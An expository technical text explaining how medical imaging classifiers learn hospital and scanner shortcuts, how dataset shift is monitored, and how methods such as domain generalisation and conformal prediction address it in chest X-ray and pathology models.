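Researchers could trace the sepsis model's shortcut to antibiotic orders because its inputs were named variables. Models that read X-rays take in pixels instead. Most are convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from those pixels, and a typical one has about seven million adjustable numbers. Developers may not notice if such a network uses a shortcut.

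### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. Labelling also differed, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

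A network trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but 0.815 in Indiana.

The joint network scored 0.931 on patients pooled from both hospitals, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, about the same as the networks trained on a single hospital. The pooled score was higher because it also compares ill patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and its AUROC was 0.861. That rule gives every Mount Sinai patient the same rank, so it can't help a doctor there tell which of them have pneumonia.

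Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore seems to come from the first score being inflated. In Indiana, the joint network scored higher than the two single-hospital networks (0.725 and 0.756), but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the difference could be due to chance.

A network can exploit differences between hospitals only if it can detect them. Another network, trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would probably not have helped much, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that scanner settings, image processing or file compression leave traces that identify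 the hospital.

Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those from its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark inverted. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images.

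To test whether differences in disease frequency between hospitals cause the shortcut, the researchers then built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
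| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced group had the worst internal score but scored higher than all four unbalanced groups on the external Indiana data. The Indiana scores are imprecise, with confidence intervals about 0.18 wide.

### How a shortcut forms

Suppose developers randomly split the 20,000 patients in the first row of that table, using 80% for training and 20% for testing, and then deploy the model at a third, hypothetical hospital. Pneumonia affects 5% of patients there, and half the images resemble Mount Sinai's because the scanner is similar.

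| | Patients | With pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, Mount Sinai | 8,000 | 792 | 9.9% |
| Training data, NIH | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Test data, Mount Sinai | 2,000 | 198 | 9.9% |
| Test data, NIH | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Third hospital, images like Mount Sinai's | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Third hospital, images like NIH's | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Training adjusts the network to lower its log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. A network that assigns everyone a 5% risk has an average loss of 0.199. If it identifies the hospital and assigns 9.9% or 0.1% accordingly, the loss falls to 0.165, even though it has used no information about the patient's lungs. Real signs of pneumonia would lower the loss further, but they are often faint and vary from patient to patient, whereas traces of the hospital appear in almost every part of every image. Since both kinds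 of feature lower the loss, the network ends up using both.

A random split cannot reveal that a network relies on the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the training and test data have the same pneumonia rate for each hospital. It does detect a network that has memorised individual patients. But the link between hospital and pneumonia holds across all 20,000 records, so a rule that relies on it also works on the test data.

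We can also work out how much the shortcut adds to the score. In 52% of all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH. Suppose a network ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, but within each hospital detects pneumonia only as well as the balanced network did, with an AUROC of 0.74. It would rank the 52% correctly, plus 74% of the 47% of pairs from the same hospital, for an overall AUROC of 0.87. The measured AUROC was 0.90.

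At the third hospital, the same rule raises the predicted risk for half the patients for no medical reason, so an ill patient whose image resembles NIH's may rank below a healthy one whose image resembles Mount Sinai's. Developers could have detected the inflated score without a third hospital by calculating the AUROC separately for Mount Sinai and NIH. But this check only works if developers know which groups to separate, and at first nobody knew about the two departments' machines.

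### COVID-19 detectors and their training data

During the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a detector could separate the two groups using any feature that distinguished the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021).

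DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The first imitated published datasets by combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second was meant to be fairer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, though the negative ones came from a single hospital and an earlier collection. The networks scored AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they had trained on. On the other dataset, the AUROC was 0.70 after training on the first dataset and 0.76 after training on the Spanish data, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

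DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's size did not cause it. The other possible explanation was concept shift, because patients whose X-rays appear in papers tend to have visible disease, while some of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

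The researchers looked for the features the classifiers used by making saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed markers.

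They then edited the images directly. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted risk rose from about one in a million to 50%, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive image's risk fell only from nearly 100% to 99%, so other features mattered too. In positive images, the shoulders tended to appear in the top corners. Moving them there in another negative image raised its predicted risk from about 1 in 76,000 to almost 1%.

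External validation can also miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and patients' positions differed in similar ways. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that detects sex will do better than chance at both without detecting the disease. Part of the 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues describe a related problem with chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube could score well in every hospital but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

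Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the network's architecture had made little difference compared with the large effect of better data. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Training methods that suppress source-specific features can't substitute for this when each source supplies only positive or only negative cases, because they would also suppress the features that identify the disease.

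### Newer models

Better data collection seems to remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to only one image property, such as contrast or sharpness. If one of these networks can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest, the dataset contains that shortcut. Both shortcuts appeared in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither appeared in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three is the source of the Spanish positive images in which DeGrave and colleagues found other shortcuts, so a dataset without contrast or sharpness shortcuts can still contain others.

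A classifier's performance can change over time even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 classifier's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, a set that extended almost a year later than the first.

Recent studies still find that accuracy depends on the site, but they don't always establish that shortcuts are the reason. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) tested two public chest X-ray classifiers on 22,433 NIH images that neither had seen in training. Their AUROCs, averaged over five findings, were only 0.733 and 0.714. Differences in labelling could explain some of this weakness. Much larger training sets have not removed the problem either. An example is the pathology model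 discussed below, which was trained on 1.6 million images with text descriptions.

### Watching for shift without correct answers

Because confirmed diagnoses often arrive late or never, researchers have developed several kinds of indirect evidence about a model's performance.

One approach compares recent images with a reference set. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) converts each image into a set of numbers, transforms them with a function $\phi$, and measures the distance between the averages of the two groups:

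$$\text{MMD}^2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(y_j)\Big\rVert^2$$

The transformation matters because two sets of images can differ and still have the same average. If two reference images have brightness 4 and 6 and two new ones have 2 and 8, both averages are 5. But if $\phi$ also includes the square of the brightness, the averages of the squares are 26 and 34, so the difference is detectable. To decide whether a distance is large enough for an alarm, Badea and colleagues pooled 200 reference images with 200 new ones, randomly split the pool into two groups 999 times, and checked how often the distance between those groups was at least as large as the original distance.

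A hospital can also monitor the model's outputs, for example with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used such charts for two commercial chest X-ray products. For each finding, they first used the patient's age and sex to estimate the chance of a positive output. Suppose that chance is 10%, and the chart should detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the chance to 18%. Each positive output then adds $\ln(0.182/0.100) = 0.60$ to a running total, and each negative one subtracts $\ln(0.900/0.818) = 0.10$. The total usually isn't allowed to fall below zero. At the 10% rate it tends to fall, and at the 18% rate it rises by an average of about 0.03 per image until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm.

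This was a simulation on past images, and the lead author works for the company behind the monitoring platform. At the one site with usable data, most findings were stable and four charts raised an alarm. The researchers ran many charts, each with a false alarm rate of about 5%, so some of the four alarms may be due to chance. A CUSUM chart also cannot distinguish a faulty model from a real change in disease, so even a perfect model would trigger an alarm if pneumonia became twice as common in winter.

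The third method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. If it makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%, about 78 of the 100 should be correct. But a hospital that doesn't have the correct answers cannot check whether the model is still calibrated.

### Detectable shift and harmful shift

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared monitoring a model's inputs with monitoring its confidence, using tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals that used the same scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner. Measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), both outside hospitals differed from the reference about 25 times as much as random batches from the reference hospitals did. Yet the model's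 AUROC for detecting tumours fell by about 0.25 at one outside hospital and rose slightly at the other. By another distance measure, the hospital where the AUROC rose was twice as far from the reference as the one where it fell.

The model's confidence fell at the outside hospital where its performance collapsed and rose at the one where it didn't. Guan and Zhou measured confidence with an index that is 0 when every predicted probability is 50% and 1 when every one is 0% or 100%. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the first hospital and rose by about 0.1 at the second. But the size of the drop was misleading. For a calibrated model, a drop of 0.06 would mean a loss of only 3 percentage points in accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with such a large fall in AUROC. The model had probably become badly overconfident. The study tested 20 batches per hospital, but because they came from only two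 outside hospitals, it provides only two independent cases.

Badea and colleagues separate three properties of a shift that a single alarm tends to combine. A shift is detectable if a statistical test can find it, task-relevant if it changes the information the model uses for its outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

Badea and colleagues showed the difference by making changes that could not do any harm. The last step of each classifier multiplies 1,024 internal numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to produce 18 outputs. If an output were simply the sum of two internal numbers, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 would leave the output the same. Their changes worked in this way and preserved all 18 outputs. MMD raised an alarm in all six trials when applied to the internal numbers, but in none when applied to the outputs.

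They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation. Monitoring the model's internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for monitoring its outputs. But the internal numbers were less useful for predicting how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score of the model's probabilities. Predictions based on them were no more accurate than assuming that every alteration worsened the score by the average amount, while predictions based on the average change in the model's probabilities had less than half the error of that assumption.

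The ranking reversed for losses in AUROC. MMD on the internal numbers was the best predictor, and the average change in probabilities was 63% worse than the simple assumption. The ranking can reverse because AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, which stays the same if brighter images raise every score equally. A hospital therefore needs to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a monitor.

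The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the researchers' preset minimum AUROC of 0.75. The result with harmless changes also held in two other models that passed 0.75, so weak classifiers do not explain it. Badea and colleagues recommend using input monitoring to prompt checks of scanners and software, output monitoring to estimate whether the task is affected, and diagnoses that arrive later to measure the actual harm.

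### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Some failures happen before an image reaches the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process CT and MRI scans, and none reads chest X-rays.

The number of times each algorithm ran per week was one of the most useful signals, and for two algorithms it fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the name of a scan type, so the software that routes images no longer recognised it. In the other, an infrastructure change had stopped images from reaching the algorithm. MMD would not have caught either failure because there were no new images to compare. Before the clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

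Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on images from a new type of CT scanner. The failures seemed unrelated until an annual review compared them and found that very large images and thin slices were the cause. Staff needed 44 minutes to prepare a case without the algorithm and 19 with it, and some failing jobs ran for over an hour before they stopped. Cook and colleagues changed the routing rules to exclude such images while the clinic developed a new model.

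A person reviews the output of all 17 algorithms, and for three of them the clinic saves the corrected outlines. These corrections come from normal work and provide the correct answers that indirect monitoring lacks. They are less reliable if reviewers begin to accept whatever the software produces. Luis and colleagues tracked how often readers accepted the output of the two chest X-ray products, and at one of two sites acceptance rose over ten sessions. Without confirmed diagnoses, they could not tell whether readers were right to trust the software more or were relying on it too much. They also lost that site's data on images and outputs because the platform deleted it after 30 days.

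### When no radiologist reads the "normal" images

Some developers want software to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for the United Kingdom, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. UK law currently prohibits autonomous reporting because a human must sign each report. Studies of such software have reported sensitivities above 99%, but reaching them meant sending between a third and nearly three-quarters of normal images to radiologists.

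Hospitals normally check quality by comparing one reader's report with another's, which they can't do if no human reads the image. The cases the software misses are then all among images that nobody has examined. Reports of patient harm are a poor substitute because staff file few of them for medical devices. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images the software classifies as normal.

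Such a sample has to be large. Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays and 0.5% of them show a disease that it missed. If radiologists re-read 500 of them, they would expect to find two or three missed cases, or five if the miss rate doubled. But even at the original rate, they would find five or more by chance about 11% of the time. With 2,000 re-reads, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, and an alarm set at 16 missed cases would detect the doubling 84% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Radiologists would then be reading a fifth of the X-rays that the software was meant to spare them from reading.

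## Tumour detection in slides from an unseen hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and increasingly scan into digital images. These images carry traces of the laboratory that made them, so models trained on them can learn shortcuts, as chest X-ray classifiers do. Researchers have tested many remedies on such images, partly because they can use a public benchmark to compare training methods on the same slides.

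### The Camelyon17 task

The benchmark comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. Its Camelyon17 dataset contains images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer. Tumour cells in these nodes mean that the cancer has spread. Five hospitals supplied ten annotated slides each. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and a model must decide whether the central square of each patch contains any tumour.

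Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches. Developers use patches from a fourth to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the fifth supplies 85,054 test patches. The researchers picked the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half the patches in every group contain tumour, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and there is no label shift.

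Laboratories usually stain such tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the staining procedure and the fluids (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*). Slides vary too with how doctors take the biopsy and how technicians prepare and slice the tissue (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*). Scanners also differ in optics, resolution, file compression and image-processing software, and like the differences in biopsy, preparation and staining, these are unrelated to whether the patient has cancer.

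Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on in-domain patches and 70.3% at the fifth hospital. The in-domain patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they are easier to classify than patches from new slides at the same hospitals would be. Part of the 23-point gap may therefore reflect differences between slides rather than between hospitals.

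To check whether the fifth hospital's images were inherently harder to classify, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. A model can therefore learn to classify these images, and adding a single local slide closed about half of the accuracy gap.

Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Accuracy at the fourth hospital varied much less and did not reliably predict which runs would do well at the fifth. A developer who trained the network once could have ended up with a model with accuracy close to 60% or close to 80% there, with no good way to tell which.

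### Methods meant to close the gap

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model settings $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training patches:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for patch $x_i$, and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. A patch counts the same whichever hospital it came from. Four alternatives change this objective:

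- Importance weighting multiplies each patch's loss by $w(x_i) = P_{\text{new}}(x_i)/P_{\text{train}}(x_i)$. If pale patches make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the new hospital's, each pale patch counts four times and every other patch counts two-thirds.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group, $\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$, where $R_g$ is the average loss at hospital $g$. If the three hospitals have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, training concentrates on the third.
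- CORAL adds a penalty when the network's internal features have different statistics at different hospitals. For hospitals $g$ and $h$ the penalty is $\lVert\mu_g-\mu_h\rVert^2 + \lVert C_g-C_h\rVert^2$, where $\mu$ is the average of the features and $C$ their covariance, which describes how they vary together.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when different hospitals would need different final classifiers for the same features. Suppose dark purple patches contain tumour 90% of the time at one hospital and 60% at another, while large nuclei indicate tumour equally well at both. A classifier that used colour would need a different weight for it at each hospital, so the penalty pushes the network towards nuclear size.

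A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues helps to explain what these methods can achieve. Let $e_S(h)$ be the error of a model $h$ on the source data, here the training hospitals, and $e_T(h)$ its error on the target data, here the new hospital. Then

$$e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'}\big[e_S(h') + e_T(h')\big].$$

The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures the difference between the two sets of images using the models under consideration. It is twice the largest change, from source to target, in how often two of those models disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any one of the models achieves on the two datasets.

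For the proof, let $h^*$ be that best joint model. Whenever $h$ is wrong at the new hospital, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds the rate at the old hospitals by at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$. At the old hospitals, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $e_S(h)+e_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

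On Camelyon17 the source error was about 7% and the target error about 30%, so the other two terms, the divergence and $\lambda$, must add up to at least 23 points. Ordinary training addresses only the source error. Group DRO also addresses source error, but for the worst training hospital instead of the average. Importance weighting shrinks the divergence by making the training images resemble the new hospital's. CORAL is also meant to reduce the divergence. IRM is best understood as a way to reduce $\lambda$, since it searches for features on which one classifier works everywhere.

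The benchmark, however, provides no images from the fifth hospital during training, so developers can't calculate importance weights, and CORAL and IRM can only make the three training hospitals more alike. Unlabelled images from the new hospital would let developers estimate the divergence, but estimating $\lambda$ would also require correct diagnoses from that hospital.

Because of this blind spot, a model can get every patch at the new hospital wrong even when the feature statistics match perfectly and the source error is zero. This happens if the network's features place the new hospital's normal patches exactly where the training hospitals' tumour patches lie, and its tumour patches where their normal patches lie. The entire error is then in $\lambda$.

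### How the methods did in 2020

Koh and colleagues compared three of the alternatives with ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | In-domain patches | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2% (5.2) | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% (5.2) | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
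| IRM | 91.6% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4% (3.6) | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |

None of the three methods beat ordinary training at the fifth hospital. With ten runs each, group DRO's 2-point deficit could easily be chance, but CORAL's 11-point deficit is more than three standard errors. All three did slightly better than ordinary training at the fourth hospital, so a developer who chose a method by its results there would have rejected ordinary training, which worked best at the fifth.

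The pattern was similar across the benchmark. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56% to 70%. Every group in that dataset also appeared in the training data, so the method could give more weight to examples from the worst-served group.

These results are a weak guide to what a pathology laboratory could achieve. CORAL was designed for cases where unlabelled images from the new site are available, and group DRO for known groups. Koh and colleagues also left out techniques specific to pathology, such as randomly varying the colours during training. They cite earlier work in which that technique closed the gap on a variant of the same dataset. It works because the developers already know that stain colour is irrelevant, whereas the general methods have to infer this from three hospitals.

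### Foundation models and the hospital's signature

Since then, pathology has largely moved to foundation models. Developers train these large networks on many slides without diagnoses, and the network learns to turn each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A hospital can then train a small classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labelled examples. The hospital a slide came from may still matter despite such broad training, because, as Kömen and colleagues explain, this training rewards a network for capturing any difference between images, including technical ones.

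De Jong and colleagues tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres, covering five types of cancer. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its centre. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest of the ratios they discuss, 0.74, and was less robust than its predecessor, which had a ratio of 0.84.

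They also traced the source of classification errors. A classifier can choose the wrong cancer type because of similar patches in its training data. By chance, one in five of those patches would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

Kömen and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 models and 34 centres and found weaknesses in every model. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the study, the embeddings revealed a slide's hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that uses the benchmark to promote its own model. But de Jong did the earlier study independently, before joining the company, and its results support the same conclusion.

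More training data seems to improve robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an earlier version of the 20-model study, which found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also reports that correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres.

To count the patches at risk, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, gave every patch its own score. Let $d_{\text{bio}}$ be the average distance to the five most similar patches with the same diagnosis from other centres, and $d_{\text{centre}}$ the average distance to the five most similar patches with a different diagnosis from the same centre. The score is

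$$\frac{d_{\text{centre}} - d_{\text{bio}}}{d_{\text{centre}} + d_{\text{bio}}}.$$

A negative score means a patch lies closer to patches from its own centre with a different diagnosis than to patches from other centres with the same diagnosis. On Camelyon data, the best median among 20 models was 0.20, which corresponds to distances of 3 and 2, respectively. The share of patches scoring zero or below ranged from 9% to 99% across models. A network trained on ordinary photographs had a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse at detecting tumours.

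All 20 models separated tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of at least 93%, but this test let them compare each patch with others from the same centre, so the result doesn't supersede the 70.3% from the unseen hospital. In a separate experiment, Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which centre and diagnosis were increasingly linked. Models with higher median scores lost less accuracy (rank correlation 0.88 at centres in the training data and 0.64 at unseen ones). The score therefore helps to choose a model, but it can't replace a test at the new centre.

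Recent attempts to repair the models look promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses slices of the same tissue that a laboratory had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Training brings a spot's embeddings under two combinations of stain and scanner closer together, and pushes the first embedding away from those of other spots under the second combination. The candidate matches all share one stain and scanner, so the model can't identify the right spot by recognising either. CORAL matches only overall statistics, so it could align tumour with normal tissue. Matching the same spot in neighbouring slices largely avoids that error.

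The training improved all seven models tested. On the benchmark's robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84 and Virchow2 from 0.86 to 0.91. The researchers also used this index to decide which version of each model to keep, so those gains are probably somewhat overstated. Average performance on a separate set of 38 classification tasks, which is better evidence, also rose for every model. Calibration got worse for several models, which matters if a laboratory uses the stated probabilities to decide which slides a pathologist must check.

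*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) penalises sensitivity to technical differences when training the final classifier and leaves the foundation model unchanged. In tests with 27,042 slides and eight foundation models, this improved robustness and accuracy.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a rule for when to defer to a pathologist. It turns any model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains only "cancer" or only "benign", the system can report that answer. If it contains both or neither, the system defers.

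The split version keeps some labelled cases, called the calibration set, out of training. Suppose a laboratory has 99 calibration cases and wants prediction sets that include the right answer 90% of the time.

1. For each calibration case, it calculates a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A biopsy with cancer to which the model gave a 95% chance of cancer scores 0.05.
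2. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position $\lceil (99+1)\times 0.90\rceil = 90$. Suppose this threshold is 0.60.
3. For a new biopsy, it scores each possible answer in the same way and keeps those at or below 0.60. If the model gives cancer a 90% chance, "cancer" scores 0.10 and "benign" 0.90, so the set contains only "cancer". At a 55% chance the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, and the set contains both.

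The guarantee comes from comparing the new biopsy's true score with the other 99. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% probability of falling within the first 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee requires no other assumption about the data, and the model need not be accurate or calibrated, although a poor model produces many sets with two answers.

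A different scanner breaks this step. Suppose 20 of the 99 calibration biopsies are pale, and all nine scores above the threshold belong to pale ones. The sets then cover all ordinary biopsies but only 11 of the 20 pale ones, or 55%. If 60% of biopsies at a new hospital are pale, coverage there falls to about $0.4 \times 100\% + 0.6 \times 55\% = 73\%$.

Under covariate shift, likelihood-ratio weights can restore the guarantee. They are the same ratios $w(x)$ as in importance weighting. Pale biopsies are three times as common at the new hospital (60% instead of 20%), so each gets a weight of 3, and ordinary ones get 0.5. The new biopsy also gets its weight, but because its true score is unknown, the method treats it as infinitely high. The threshold $q$ is then the lowest score that satisfies

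$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \;\ge\; 0.90.$$

For a new pale biopsy, the total weight is $79\times0.5 + 20\times3 + 3 = 102.5$. At most a tenth of that, 10.25, may lie above the threshold. The new biopsy takes up 3, which leaves room for two pale calibration cases instead of nine, so the threshold moves from the 90th score to the 97th. More sets will contain both answers, and coverage returns to at least 90%.

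This works only if the laboratory knows the ratio. In practice it must estimate the ratio from unlabelled images, which makes the guarantee approximate. Like importance weighting, the method fails for images unlike any in the calibration set.

### Prostate biopsies from other scanners and laboratories

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested the unweighted method on prostate biopsies. They trained an ensemble on 6,951 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and calibrated it on another 837, setting separate thresholds for cancer and benign tissue to target 99.9% coverage.

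On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system made one error, a missed cancer, and deferred 22% of cases. Without conformal prediction it made 14 errors. However, the 99.9% target was stricter than the calibration data could support. With 366 cancers in the calibration set, a new cancer has a 1 in 367 chance of scoring worse than all of them. The method can therefore guarantee at most about 99.7% for cancers while still ruling any out. At that rate, we would expect about one error among the 354 cancers in the test, which matches the result.

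Grading how aggressive a cancer looks is harder than detecting it, and pathologists often disagree about the grade. With a target of 80%, the prediction sets missed the reference grade in 18% of cancers, within the 20% that the target allows. Olsson and colleagues also compared such sets with the votes of 23 specialists on 87 other biopsies, and the sets included 83% of the individual votes. A set with two neighbouring grades can therefore be more informative than a single grade, which doesn't show the disagreement.

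To isolate the effect of the scanner, the researchers trained a version of the system only on images from one manufacturer's scanner. They then tested it on 449 slides scanned on both that scanner and another. Coverage held on the familiar scanner but not on the other, although the tissue, stain and diagnoses were identical. It also failed on 330 slides from another Swedish hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway.

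Olsson and colleagues argue that such failures are useful because they can reveal a shift. They compared the new predictions with those from the calibration set, using a standard statistical test of whether two samples share a distribution. The test detected the new scanner after about 49 slides, the other Swedish hospital after 10 and Stavanger after 12.

These small numbers may partly reflect a different mix of patients. Cancer made up 44% of the calibration set, but 67% of the slides from the second Swedish hospital and 29% of those from Stavanger. If the test used only the predictions, the different mix alone could make the distributions differ. The scanner experiment doesn't have this problem, because the same slides passed the test when the scanner matched.

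The method was also useful for rare tissue types. On 179 biopsies with unusual cancers or benign tissue that resembles cancer, the system without conformal prediction made 44 errors. With it, the system made three errors and deferred 143 cases. For adenosis, a benign condition, the original system was wrong in 16 of 36 cases, and the conformal version deferred all 36. No theorem guarantees this result, since such tissue was scarce or absent in the calibration set. The system deferred so many cases because the model's predictions were uncertain for most of these images.

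### When the model is confidently wrong

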